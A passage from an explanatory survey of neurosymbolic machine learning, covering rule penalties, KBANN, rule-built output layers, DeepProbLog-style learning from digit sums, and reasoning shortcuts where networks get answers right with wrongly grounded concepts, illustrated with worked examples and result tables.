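ELMo without the rule did better on "but" sentences than the ordinary network with it, and adding the rule to ELMo gave no statistically significant improvement. The distance between the network's answers and the rule-corrected ones was 0.27 for the ordinary network, 0.26 after training with the teacher, and 0.13 with ELMo. Pretraining thus taught the network far more of the rule than the teacher did. ELMo is small by 2026 standards, so a current language model would presumably gain even less from the rule.

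The rule is also imperfect. Nine crowdworkers rated each "but" sentence, and Krishna and colleagues repeated the test without the ambiguous ones. The clearer the remaining sentences, the less the rule helped, and on the clearest ones it lowered accuracy. The rule is still a popular example. *Learning from Noisy Crowd Labels with Logics* (2023) uses it to help a classifier learn from labels that crowdworkers sometimes got wrong.

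### Prototype rules and very small training sets

If rules make up for missing labels, their benefit should grow as labels become fewer. Protopapadakis, Makantasis and Giannoutakis (2026), in *Prototype-Rule Neurosymbolic Regularization for Rank-Constrained Tensor Neural Networks under Label Scarcity*, tested this on aerial and satellite images with 103 to 204 colour bands, in which a network must identify the crop or land cover at each point. Their rule requires an example of a class to be closer to that class's prototype than to any other. A prototype is a typical feature vector, which starts as the average of the labelled examples and then changes during training. Let $d^+$ be an example's distance from its own prototype and $d^-$ its distance from the nearest other one. The penalty is the average of

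$$\frac{d^+}{\tau} + \max(0,\; m + d^+ - d^-)$$

with $\tau = 0.25$ and $m = 0.1$. The first part pulls an example towards its own prototype, and the second keeps the others at least $m$ further away. The penalty had a weight of 0.1 in every experiment. In a second version, the distances also influenced the final prediction. These are the changes in F1, averaged over classes, when the training and test areas were geographically separate:

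| Image | Rule in training only | Rule in training and prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Botswana | +7.94 | +8.82 |
| Indian Pines | +5.28 | +5.49 |
| Pavia University | +1.63 | +1.59 |
| Salinas | +0.13 | −0.62 |

Here, unlike in the work on "but", most of the effect came from training. But the results come from a single random seed and only two or three ways of dividing each image. Changing the seed alone moved Krishna and colleagues' baseline by almost four points. In a separate experiment with fewer labels, the gain for Botswana was never more than 2.92 points.

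That experiment varied the number of labelled examples per class. Averaged over the four images, the full method's gain was:

| Labels per class | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in F1 (points) | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.97 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.49 |

The rule helped on average at every size, but the gain did not grow steadily as labels became scarcer. Protopapadakis and colleagues fitted a trend line for each network design and each division of the images. In 22 of 32 cases the gain was larger with fewer labels, but none of the four designs showed a statistically significant trend.

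The kind of rule may explain this. The prototypes come from the same labels as the rest of the training, so the rule adds no outside facts about crops or soil, as Protopapadakis and colleagues acknowledge. With two labelled examples per class, each prototype starts as an average of only two points, so the rule is less reliable when labels are scarce, which is when it would be most useful. A rule written by an expert would not have this weakness, so the study does not show whether such rules help more when labels are scarce.

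### No guarantee, and a weight to choose

A penalty discourages violations during training but does not guarantee that the network follows the rule. With the semantic loss, 30% of the paths and 45% of the rankings on new inputs still broke the rule. Training can also leave small violations in place when they allow a better fit to the labels. If a single violation would be dangerous, the rule has to be built into the network or enforced by a final check.

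The penalty's weight is also hard to choose. If it is too small, the rule has no effect, and if it is too large, the network satisfies the rule but fits the labels less well. Xu and colleagues chose 0.005 for images, 0.25 for rankings and 0.5 for paths, a hundredfold range. Tuning the weight takes labelled validation data, which are scarce in the situations where the method should help. Protopapadakis and colleagues avoided tuning by using one weight everywhere, but they note that tuning might have improved some of their results.

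A low penalty also does not show that the network has learned to recognize what the rule's terms refer to. A network that never detects a red shoulder patch satisfies the rule about gulls on every picture. In *Neural Feature-Adaptation for Symbolic Predictions Using Pre-Training and Semantic Loss* (Shah, Agrawal and colleagues, 2022), a network trained with a semantic loss classified about 80% of small chess positions correctly but identified the pieces that justified the answer in only about 0.1% of them.

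## Logical rules built into the network

A network trained with a penalty for breaking a rule can still break it on a new picture. Researchers can avoid this by building the rule into the network. In the oldest method, the rules set the starting weights, which training may then revise. In later methods, all the network's outputs must pass through a final layer or short program that permanently contains the rule.

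### One rule, one unit

Towell and Shavlik (1994), in *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks*, describe a method called KBANN that gives each rule its own unit. The unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up, subtracts a threshold $\theta$ and applies the sigmoid function:

$$a = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\sum_i w_i x_i - \theta)}}$$

Conditions that must be true get a weight of $\omega$, and conditions that must be false get $-\omega$. If $P$ conditions must be true, the threshold is $(P - \tfrac{1}{2})\,\omega$. Towell and Shavlik found that $\omega = 4$ worked well. The rule "if A and not B, then C" therefore has weights of 4 and −4 and a threshold of 2:

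| A | B | Weighted sum minus threshold | Output for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | False | 2 | 0.88 |
| True | True | −2 | 0.12 |
| False | False | −2 | 0.12 |
| False | True | −6 | 0.002 |

The output exceeds 0.5 only in the first row, as the rule requires. For "or", the threshold is $\omega/2$, so one true condition is enough. If two longer rules lead to the same conclusion, each needs its own unit, because a single unit could respond to a mixture of conditions from both. When the conclusion of one rule is a condition of another, the units form layers.

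Towell and Shavlik then add inputs that the rules do not mention and fully connect neighbouring layers, giving the new connections weights near zero, so that the network can learn what the experts left out. They train it by ordinary gradient descent, but with cross-entropy instead of the squared error that was usual at the time. A network built from rules starts with outputs near 0 or 1, where the sigmoid is almost flat, so squared error hardly corrects its mistakes. If a unit outputs 0.01 when the right answer is 1, squared error gives a slope of about 0.01, while cross-entropy gives 0.99.

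### Finding promoters in DNA

The best-known test of KBANN concerns promoters, short stretches of DNA just before a gene, where an enzyme attaches to start copying it. The data are 53 promoters and 53 other sequences, each 57 letters long. A colleague drew up 14 rules from the biological literature, which require patterns such as TTGACA and TATAAT at certain distances before the gene. Taken literally, the rules are so strict that they recognise none of the 53 promoters.

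Each system trained on 105 sequences and was tested on the one left out, and the experimenters repeated this for all 106. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Molecular Biology (Promoter Gene Sequences)* lists the errors:

| System | Errors out of 106 |
|---|---|
| KBANN | 4 |
| Ordinary network with one hidden layer | 8 |
| A biologist's hand-made method | 12 |
| Nearest neighbours | 13 |
| Decision tree | 19 |

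The difference between the two networks is only four sequences, so the learning curves are more informative. With very few training sequences, KBANN's error rate was about 20 percentage points below the ordinary network's, and with 80 it was about 4 points below. KBANN needed about 15 sequences to come within five points of its final error rate, while the ordinary network needed more than 50 to approach its own. However, the rules come from the work of the same biologist, who had studied known promoters, so they may already reflect some of the test sequences.

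The second task was to find splice junctions, the points where a cell cuts superfluous pieces out of a gene's sequence, using a set of 3,190 examples. With small training sets, KBANN again led the ordinary network by about 20 points, and it needed about a third as many examples to get close to its final accuracy. But with the largest training set, about 2,400 sequences, it was two points behind. Towell and Shavlik suggest that the rules for this task were too sparse, or that the rules kept the network close to the experts' solution when the data supported a better one.

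They also tested where KBANN's gain on promoters came from, using controls that few later papers match. A network with KBANN's connections but random weights did worse than KBANN and no better than the ordinary network. This may help explain why the biological pathway networks that Caranzano and colleagues tested gained nothing from their wiring, since known pathways determined their connections but not their weights. Another control, an ordinary network connected mainly to the DNA positions that the rules mention, beat the fully connected network but not KBANN, so part of the benefit came from focusing on those positions.

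Towell and Shavlik then damaged the rules to see how well KBANN coped. It still beat the ordinary network when they added one irrelevant condition for every two real ones, but not when they reversed 30% of the conditions. It tolerated the loss of only about 10% of the rules. Irrelevant conditions do little harm because training can reduce their weights, whereas reversed conditions start the network off in the wrong direction.

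Training makes the network more accurate but harder to interpret. Towell and Shavlik list people's inability to understand what the trained network has learned as a limitation, and they leave extracting new rules to separate work. A rival system, FOCL, revised the rules directly in logical form, which kept them readable. With 80 examples, however, its error rate was 14.2%, compared with 7.5% for KBANN. Hooshyar, Azevedo and Yang (2023), in *Augmenting Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Knowledge*, revived KBANN to model how well players of an educational game had learned computational thinking, and extracted rules from the trained network to explain its predictions.

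### From text patterns to a recurrent network

Many companies still sort text with regular expressions, which are patterns that describe sequences of words. One such pattern labels any question containing "how far", "how long" or "distance" as a question about distance. *Cold-Start and Interpretability* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) turns patterns like this into a network that gives nearly the same answers as the patterns before any training.

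A standard algorithm first converts the pattern into a finite automaton, a machine that reads one word at a time and moves between a few states. For this pattern, three states are enough: still waiting, just read "how", and match found. Jiang and colleagues write the active states as a vector $h$ and the moves that each word allows as a matrix $T$ of zeros and ones. Reading the word $x_t$ is then a multiplication:

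$$h_t = h_{t-1}\, T[x_t]$$

For the sentence "tell me how far", the vector changes as follows:

| Word read | Still waiting | Just read "how" | Match found |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| tell | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| me | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| how | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| far | 1 | 0 | 1 |

This automaton is already a recurrent network because it updates a vector after every word, and gradient descent can adjust its zeros and ones. A full matrix for every word would contain too many weights, so Jiang and colleagues compress the matrices. They also mix in pretrained word vectors so that the network can treat similar words alike after training.

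They compared this network with a BiGRU, an ordinary recurrent network that reads each sentence in both directions. The tasks were to sort questions about flights into 26 classes, sort general questions into six, and detect spam in text messages. These are the accuracies in per cent:

| Training data | Flights: from rules | Flights: BiGRU | Questions: from rules | Questions: BiGRU | Spam: from rules | Spam: BiGRU |
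|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.53 | guessing | 61.95 | guessing | 93.00 | guessing |
| 1% | 90.43 | 70.69 | 67.75 | 62.70 | 93.10 | 89.60 |
| 10% | 90.79 | 88.35 | 79.60 | 80.05 | 96.75 | 95.95 |
| 100% | 96.52 | 96.75 | 91.30 | 91.50 | 98.80 | 98.40 |

The rules add almost 20 points on flights with 1% of the data and nothing with all of it. But the original expressions, without any network, score 87.0%, 64.4% and 93.2% on the three tasks, which beats the BiGRU trained on 1%. Most of the advantage with 1% of the data therefore comes from the rules themselves. Converting them into a network adds about three points on the first two tasks and none on spam.

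Writing the rules also took work. The rule sets contain 27, 68 and 36 expressions, while one per cent of the data is only 40 to 50 sentences, plus as many again for tuning. The BiGRU had nearly caught up by 400 to 500 labelled sentences, so the rules save labour only if writing a few dozen good expressions is easier than labelling that many sentences.

The same automaton-based network with random starting weights reached only 92.16%, 80.60% and 95.40% on the full data. The rules therefore help this network even when data are plentiful, but mainly by making up for a design that is hard to train from scratch, since the BiGRU did much better than the randomly started network without using rules. Using rules may not require a special design. When Jiang and colleagues used the rules to label the training sentences and gave a BiGRU the rule matches as extra inputs, it scored 86.42%, 64.85% and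 92.75% with no human labels, about as well as the rules themselves.

Rounding the trained weights to zeros and ones turns the network back into readable regular expressions. The pattern for questions about aircraft had gained the words "jet" and "737". On general questions, the recovered rules scored 73.6%, up from 64.4% for the original rules. The network they came from scored 91.3%, so the recovered rules leave out much of what it uses.

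Two related methods aim for the same balance. In *Generalize Symbolic Knowledge with Neural Rule Engine*, Li, Xu and Lu (2018) replace single steps of an expression, such as finding a word, with small trained networks. They report that the rules then find many more of the relevant texts while precision stays high. In *Neuralizing Regular Expressions for Slot Filling*, Jiang, Jin and Tu (2021) extend the automaton method to extract pieces of information from a sentence. The extended method again did best with few or no training examples and was only competitive with many.

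### Output layers that cannot break the rule

In both KBANN and the automaton network, training can override a rule. A rule that must never be violated can be put in a final layer that training cannot change.

A class hierarchy is the simplest case. Every gull is a bird, so a network should never be more confident of "gull" than of "bird". Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz (2020), in *Coherent Hierarchical Multi-Label Classification Networks*, guarantee this by giving each class the highest score found among itself and all the classes below it:

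$$\text{out}(A) = \max_{B \,\in\, A \text{ and below}} h_B$$

The answers agree with the hierarchy at any threshold the user sets for a "yes". The layer has no weights, but it needs its own loss. Suppose a picture shows a bird that is not a gull, and the network gives "gull" 0.3 and "bird" 0.1. The layer raises "bird" to 0.3 by copying the gull unit's score. With ordinary cross-entropy, the label "not a gull" pushes the gull unit's score down with a slope of 1.4, but the label "bird" pushes it up with a slope of 3.3. Training therefore raises the score for "gull", the wrong answer, and leaves the bird unit unchanged.

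When the label is "yes", Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz solve this by taking the maximum only over classes that are true of the picture. The gull score then falls and the bird score rises. On an artificial task with nine related classes, the new loss increased the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.938 to 0.974. They report that the complete method beat earlier ones on 20 real datasets.

Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, handle rules of any logical form. Their layer sets the probability of every forbidden combination of outputs to zero and rescales the rest:

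$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{q(y \mid x)\; c(x, y)}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} q(y \mid x)\; c(x, y)$$

Here $q$ is the network's own probability for the combination $y$, and $c$ is 1 if the combination satisfies the rule and 0 if it does not. The earlier bird, with 0.9 for "red shoulder patch" and 0.6 for "gull", shows the effect of the rule that forbids both together:

| Combination | Before | After |
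|---|---|---|
| Patch and gull | 0.54 | 0 |
| Patch only | 0.36 | 0.78 |
| Gull only | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Neither | 0.04 | 0.09 |

The probability of "gull" falls from 0.60 to 0.13. The divisor $Z$ is 0.46, the same number that appeared in the semantic loss of Xu and colleagues, but it now has the opposite effect on training. The loss for a correct combination $y$ is

$$-\log p(y \mid x) = -\log q(y \mid x) + \log Z(x)$$

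whereas the semantic loss is $-\log Z$. The network no longer earns anything by obeying the rule on its own, because the layer will enforce it anyway. If someone later removes the layer, the network underneath may break the rule often.

Ahmed and colleagues turn both $q$ and the rule into circuits like those Xu and colleagues built for their rules, so the layer can compute $Z$ exactly. The layer can also represent outputs that depend on each other. They report higher accuracy than rival methods on class hierarchies, paths and rankings, with no rule violations, whereas many remained with the semantic loss.

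One can also enforce a rule after training, by searching for the most probable combination of answers that satisfies it. Rajaby Faghihi, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *DomiKnowS*, compared this with using the rule in training. Their test had linked questions about a paragraph, whose answers must be consistent with one another:

| Use of the rules | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 74.22% |
| Penalty in training | 76.59% |
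| Search at the end | 79.05% |
| Both | 80.35% |

Most of the gain came from the last step, as it had in Krishna and colleagues' work on "but". On a second task, identifying who works for whom in news text, using rules in training made no difference. The final search added 1.3 points with all the data and 0.6 with a quarter of it, so the rules did not help more on this task when data were scarce.

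### Learning digits from their sums

A rule can also stand in for missing labels. *DeepProbLog* (2018) describes a programming language in which logical rules can call a neural network. In its standard example, the program receives two pictures of handwritten digits, labeled only with their sum. A rule states that if the first picture shows $m$ and the second shows $n$, the sum is $m + n$.

Let $p_1(m)$ be the network's probability that the first picture shows $m$, and $p_2(n)$ the same for the second. Four pairs of digits add up to 3, so

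$$P(\text{sum} = 3) = p_1(0)\,p_2(3) + p_1(1)\,p_2(2) + p_1(2)\,p_2(1) + p_1(3)\,p_2(0)$$

The loss is $-\log P$. Each term of $P$ is a product, so the slope of $P$ with respect to $p_1(1)$ is $p_2(2)$. The higher the probability the network assigns to the second picture being a 2, the more strongly training raises the probability that the first is a 1.

Suppose the first picture is a badly written 1, to which the network gives 0.4 for "1", 0.5 for "7" and 0.1 for "2". For the second picture it gives 0.6 for "2", 0.3 for "3" and 0.1 for "1". Only two of the four products are above zero, 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 and 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and $P$ is 0.25. If $z_k$ is the first picture's score for digit $k$ before the softmax, then

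$$\frac{\partial(-\log P)}{\partial z_k} = p_1(k) - \frac{p_1(k)\,p_2(3-k)}{P}$$

The fraction is the share of $P$ that comes from digit $k$, which is 0.96 for "1", 0.04 for "2" and zero for "7". Training therefore treats these shares as if they were the picture's label, raising the network's output for "1" and lowering it for "7", although the picture is unlabelled.

At the start of training, when all digits seem equally likely, a sum of 3 supports 0, 1, 2 and 3 equally. But a sum of 0 can only come from two zeros, and 18 only from two nines, so these sums act as ordinary digit labels and help to resolve the ambiguous ones. Even so, the network can get sums right while misreading the digits.

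An ordinary network trained on the same pairs would have to learn addition as well as the shapes of the digits, and it would work only on pairs. The program for longer numbers in *DeepProbLog* keeps the digit classifier and changes only the rule, which now multiplies by ten for each position. The extended version, *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (2019), adds tests in which the program must learn some of its own probabilities along with the network.

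Naik, Tsamoura and colleagues (2026), in *On Improving Neurosymbolic Learning by Exploiting the Representation Space*, give figures for Scallop, a later system of the same type. It learned from sums of three or four digits, and the table shows how many single digits it then read correctly:

| Training data | Sums of three | Sums of four |
|---|---|---|
| 100 sums | 43.5% | 24.3% |
| Full training set | 99.1% | 99.1% |

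With the full training set, the result is close to what networks achieve when every digit has a label. With 100 sums, the result is poor, even though those sums contain 300 or 400 pictures. Xu and colleagues' basic network had reached 78% from 100 labelled digits. The networks differ, but a sum clearly gives less information about a picture than a label does. The method is useful mainly where totals already exist and labels do not, as with a shop's old handwritten receipts.

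### What exact rules cost

Two digits can produce a given sum in at most 10 ways, three digits in at most 75, four in at most 670, and six in at most 55,252. A program can avoid listing all these combinations by adding one digit at a time and keeping only the probability of each possible running total. No polynomial-time method is known for rules in general, because computing the exact probability that a rule holds is #P-complete, which puts it among the hardest counting problems.

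Feldstein, Dilkas and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping the Neuro-Symbolic AI Landscape by Architectures*, point out that 100 yes-or-no statements have $2^{100}$ possible combinations. Reasoning about them takes less computation when most statements do not affect each other. In one of their examples, a question about seven statements can be answered by comparing two numbers instead of checking all 128 combinations, because two facts are already known and make most of the other statements irrelevant. The circuits of Ahmed and colleagues use the same kind of structure. Their running time is proportional to their size, but a rule with many interdependent statements can require an enormous circuit.

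More combinations also weaken the training signal. If the only label is that the largest of four digits is a 9, then 3,439 of the 10,000 possible combinations fit, and faster hardware would not make the label more informative.

Someone also has to write the rules. KBANN did worst where the biological literature contained only a sparse description. Feldstein and colleagues believe that few practitioners use these systems because doing so requires knowledge of both logic and neural networks.

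A fixed rule also excludes true exceptions. If a final layer enforced the earlier rule that anything that flies and lays eggs is a bird, it would assign the correct description of a butterfly a probability of exactly zero. The loss would be infinite, so the layer could not learn from butterflies, however many the training set contained. But KBANN could gradually reduce the weights of such a rule.

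### Approximations, and models that already know the symbols

Most current systems avoid the full calculation. Scallop keeps only the most probable combinations. In the example with a sum of 3, the most probable one alone gives 0.24, close to the exact 0.25. Early in training, though, all combinations look about equally likely, so Scallop may keep the wrong ones. Dolphin uses a form of fuzzy logic instead, and ISED tries a random sample of combinations. *On Scaling Neurosymbolic Programming through Guided Logical Inference* (2025) cites other approximate methods, including one for DeepProbLog itself.

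These methods make it possible to train on larger problems, but the network does not always learn from them. With the full training set, Dolphin read 75% of digits correctly after training on sums of 40 digits. When trained on the largest of 40 digits instead, it read 11% correctly, about the same as guessing.

In February 2026, Naik and colleagues proposed comparing the pictures before training to discard unlikely combinations of digits. Suppose one pair of digits adds up to 8, which allows nine combinations, and another pair adds up to 2. If the first pictures in the two pairs look nearly the same, they should show the same digit, which can only be 0, 1 or 2. That leaves three combinations for the first pair: 0 and 8, 1 and 7, or 2 and 6.

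Similar pictures can show different digits. If the first picture also resembled one from a pair that adds up to 16, assuming that the two show the same digit would make it at least a 7, and no combination would be left. The method, called CLIPPER, therefore searches for the set of similarities that rules out the most combinations while leaving at least one for every training example. Either a pretrained network or the network being trained can judge the similarity.

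When Scallop was trained on 100 sums of three digits, CLIPPER raised its accuracy from 43% to 60%. With the full training set, CLIPPER added at most 0.2 percentage points. When Naik and colleagues replaced the digits with CIFAR-10 photographs, accuracy fell slightly in most tests with Scallop, for example from 91.7% to 90.6%. In the digit tests, CLIPPER removed about a fifth of the combinations, but in 4% to 11% of cases it also removed the correct one. These errors matter more when the data would have been sufficient without CLIPPER.

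The gain with few examples is also uncertain. It averages three runs that varied by 14 to 22 points. Two versions of CLIPPER improved Dolphin's results by about 17 points when it processed 64 examples at a time, but worsened them by 7 and 8 points when it processed 32. The largest improvement was in matching videos to descriptions of the actions in them, where Dolphin's accuracy rose from 34% to 87% in a single run with 500 training examples.

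Naik and colleagues also mention a more direct option, from Stein and colleagues (2025), of having a large pretrained model name the symbols. They object that this is expensive, and describe it as a special case of their own method that keeps only the combination that best fits the model's answers. For handwritten digits, it removes the learning problem, because a model that can already read them needs only the rule for addition and no training sums. The rule still produces the answer and can reveal a misread digit when the true total is known, but it no longer reduces the number of labels needed.

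## Right answers from wrong concepts

A network that learns digits from their sums can get the sums right while misreading the digits, much as Shah and colleagues' network classified chess positions correctly without identifying the pieces. Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut. The answers are right and the rule is satisfied, but the concepts do not match their names. Unlike leakage, which adds extra information to a concept score, a shortcut gives the score the wrong meaning.

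Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, give the example of a self-driving car with the rule "if there is a pedestrian or a red light, stop". A network that classifies pedestrians as red lights will still stop at the right moments. Its explanation, "red light", is readable, and it is faithful because the model derived its answer from its red-light score, but it is false when the street has a pedestrian and no red light. Building a rule into a network can make its explanations faithful in this sense without making them true. The error becomes dangerous if someone reuses the network in an ambulance that may pass red lights in an emergency, because the ambulance would then drive on when there are pedestrians in the road.

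### Six ways to read five digits

Suppose a network sees handwritten digits in only four combinations, with the sums as the only labels: 0 + 6 = 6, 2 + 8 = 10, 4 + 6 = 10 and 4 + 8 = 12. It reads each picture separately. If $r(0)$ is the digit it reports for a picture of a 0, and so on, it gets every sum right when

$$r(0)+r(6)=6,\quad r(2)+r(8)=10,\quad r(4)+r(6)=10,\quad r(4)+r(8)=12$$

There are five unknowns and only four equations, so one value is free. Let $r(0) = s$. The first equation then gives $r(6) = 6 - s$, the third gives $r(4) = 4 + s$, the fourth gives $r(8) = 8 - s$, and the second gives $r(2) = 2 + s$. Every reading must be a digit from 0 to 9, and $4 + s$ exceeds 9 once $s$ is above 5. That leaves six solutions:

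| $s$ | Reads 0 as | Reads 2 as | Reads 4 as | Reads 6 as | Reads 8 as | Answer to 0 + 8 | Answer to 2 + 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 12 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 14 |
| 5 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 1 | 3 | 8 | 16 |

Only the first row is correct. In each of the others, the network misreads every digit. More pictures of the same four combinations would not rule out these shortcuts. A test on the new pair 0 and 8 would not reveal them either, because one reading is too high by as much as the other is too low. A test on the new pair 2 and 4 would reveal all five.

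Marconato and colleagues combine these sums with four sums of odd digits (1 + 5, 3 + 7, 1 + 9 and 3 + 9) in a test called MNIST-EvenOdd. They count seven solutions for each group of four sums, but only six satisfy all four equations in a group. The two groups share no digits, so there are 6 × 6 = 36 consistent ways to read all ten digits.

### Counting shortcuts before training

The general method is the same. Let $g$ be the true concepts in a picture, $\beta$ the rule that turns concepts into an answer, and $\alpha$ a relabelling of the concepts. The number of shortcuts is

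$$N = \sum_{\alpha} \mathbb{1}\big[\beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g) \text{ for every } g \text{ in the training data}\big] - 1$$

The bracket adds 1 for each relabelling that leaves every training answer unchanged, and the final $-1$ excludes the correct one. For the four sums above, $N = 5$.

According to Marconato and colleagues, this number depends on four factors: the rule, the combinations of concepts that occur in training, the loss, and the network's architecture, which limits the possible relabellings. The formula does not include the number of pictures. When training covers all 100 pairs of digits, the pairs of equal digits rule out every wrong relabelling, because $r(c) + r(c) = 2c$ has only one solution, $r(c) = c$. This is why Scallop could learn to read digits from sums.

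That argument holds only if the network reads each digit separately. A network that reads both pictures at once can read a 1 and a 3 as a 3 and a 1 and still get the sum right. Marconato and colleagues trained such networks on all 100 pairs and, for each method, examined 30 runs that fitted the sums almost perfectly. A shortcut appeared in 96.7% of the runs with DeepProbLog, 82.9% with the semantic loss and 100% with Logic Tensor Networks. It appeared in none of the runs where the network read each digit separately.

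When a network predicts all the concepts jointly, it can map each of the $M$ combinations that fit an answer to any of those $M$ and still answer correctly. If every combination occurs in training, that answer multiplies the number of consistent relabellings by $M^M$. In Marconato and colleagues' driving task, one answer fits 280 combinations, and their formula gives about $10^{903}$ consistent relabellings for the whole task.

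Some rules are ambiguous even when the data are complete and the network reads each input separately. Suppose a network learns to recognize rock, paper and scissors only from who won each game. Swapping rock and paper would reverse some of the results, so training rules it out. But if the network takes rock for paper, paper for scissors and scissors for rock, every result stays the same. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) constructs another such example and concludes that ruling out swaps between two concepts is not enough, because longer cycles can remain.

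### When right answers guarantee right concepts

The formula counts only fixed relabellings, but a network can also divide its probability among several. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, derive conditions that cover both cases. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, restate the result for fixed rules. If $N = 0$, any model that fits the answers perfectly must have the right concepts, provided that:

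- each picture determines its concepts,
- the concepts determine the answer, and
- dividing probability between two readings with different answers always makes the model less certain of its answer.

DeepProbLog and the semantic loss meet the last condition, and Logic Tensor Networks meet it with suitable operators.

This guarantee assumes unlimited data. Marconato and colleagues' 2026 overview also describes a result by Wang, Tsamoura and Roth (2023) for finite data, where one classifier reads $k$ objects separately. The rule must give a different answer for each repeated concept, as addition does for 1 + 1 and 2 + 2, and such repeats must occur in training. The four sums above have none. As the error on the answers shrinks, the error on the concepts is then at most of the order of

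$$(\text{error on answers})^{1/k}$$

The number of examples needed to guarantee a concept error of $\epsilon$ grows roughly as $1/\epsilon^k$. Cutting the error to a tenth could take about 100 times as many sums of two digits, or 10,000 times as many sums of four digits. These are worst-case figures, but Scallop also learned less from 100 sums of four digits than from 100 sums of three.

### Digits and driving scenes

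On MNIST-EvenOdd, the three methods had F1 scores of 85 to 99 (out of 100) for the sums and below 1 for the digits. Marconato and colleagues also tested DeepProbLog on BDD-OIA, a set of photographs from cars. The program must decide whether the car may go forward, stop, turn left or turn right, using traffic rules and 21 concepts such as "red light" and "person":

| Training | F1 for actions | F1 for concepts |
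|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| Actions, with an entropy term | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| Actions and concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| Concept labels only | 64.8 | 60.3 |

A network trained directly on the concepts scored 60.3, so part of the low concept score comes from difficult pictures and poor annotations. The other 21 points of the shortfall are what the network trained on actions and rules failed to learn. The model with better concepts was slightly worse at choosing actions, so selecting a model by its actions would have meant picking one with worse concepts.

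*A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) collects such tasks in rsbench, which includes generators for new test pictures and a program, countrss, that counts the consistent relabellings before any training. If the answer is "yes" only when three bits are all 1, countrss finds six relabellings, one for each way of ordering the bits. If the answer is whether the number of 1s is odd, it finds 24, because flipping any two bits also leaves the answer unchanged. With a single training example, the count for this second task is 192 instead of 24.

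They also compared five kinds of model. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the F1 score for the answers, then the score for the concepts. The shape task is to decide whether groups of coloured shapes follow the same pattern. The driving scenes are computer-generated. In the last column, the scenes contain the same concepts, but new rules allow emergency vehicles to pass red lights.

| Model | Digit sums | Shapes | Driving | Driving, new rules (answers only) |
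|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 94 / 6 | 87 / 25 | 80 / 49 | 62 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 66 / 5 | 77 / 35 | 82 / 46 | 72 |
| Concept bottleneck, a few concept labels | 89 / 44 | 36 / 59 | 60 / 61 | 45 |
| Ordinary network | 57 / 7 | 72 / 33 | 93 / 44 | 47 |
| CLIP | 62 / 4 | 99 / 32 | 90 / 43 | 81 |

The two methods with built-in rules scored barely higher on concepts than an ordinary network without rules. The comparison is inexact because Bortolotti and colleagues had to extract concepts from the ordinary network and CLIP with a separate tool, which can add errors. Still, the result seriously weakens the claim that rules make concepts meaningful. The bottleneck, the only model given concept labels, had the best concept scores on all three tasks.

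Every model did worse under the new rules. CLIP's performance dropped the least despite its low concept score, so that score alone does not predict how much a model's performance will drop.

### Labels for a few concepts

In the example with four sums, one labelled digit is enough in theory. If the network must read 4 as 4, then $s = 0$ and every other digit follows. Marconato and colleagues tried this on MNIST-EvenOdd by labelling 4s and 9s, which should settle both groups. They also tried an entropy term, which rewards the network for using all ten digits equally often, and a reconstruction term, which requires a second network to redraw the picture from the reported digits and some information about handwriting style. Each pair again gives F1 for the sums and for the digits:

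| Addition to training | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1 / 0.1 | 99.3 / 0.2 | 98.1 / 0.3 |
| Labels for 4 and 9 | 84.9 / 0.1 | 99.3 / 21.5 | 98.1 / 0.2 |
| Entropy | 98.1 / 0.1 | 99.4 / 0.1 | 81.9 / 53.9 |
| Reconstruction | 79.8 / 0.1 | 99.5 / 0.1 | 76.3 / 0.0 |
| Labels and entropy | 91.9 / 88.0 | 99.4 / 41.5 | 98.2 / 98.6 |
| All three | 95.4 / 96.2 | 99.5 / 47.2 | 98.1 / 98.5 |

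Labels alone barely helped two of the methods, although in theory they suffice. The theory describes the best possible solutions, which gradient descent evidently did not reach. Labels and entropy complement each other. The entropy term discourages readings that use some digits twice and others never, but it cannot detect a complete exchange of even and odd digits, which the labels for 4 and 9 can. The semantic loss benefited less, probably because this version used an extra trainable layer to predict the sum, which could compensate for misread digits.

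In more complicated tasks, ruling out every shortcut may require labels for every combination of concepts. Even without that requirement, labelling 21 concepts in the roughly 16,000 training photographs of BDD-OIA takes about 340,000 labels, five times as many as labelling the four actions. Another method needs only a few labelled examples per concept and compares new pictures with their average; Marconato and colleagues' 2026 overview attributes it to Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025). In theory this works as well as labelling every picture, but only if the concepts form separate clusters in the network's features. It prevented shortcuts on digits and shapes but not on the driving photographs.

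### A second task

A network can also learn several tasks that depend on the same concepts. If the training data in the example gave the product of each pair as well as the sum, 0 × 6 = 0 would require $s(6-s) = 0$. No value of $s$ from 1 to 5 satisfies this, so only the correct reading is left.

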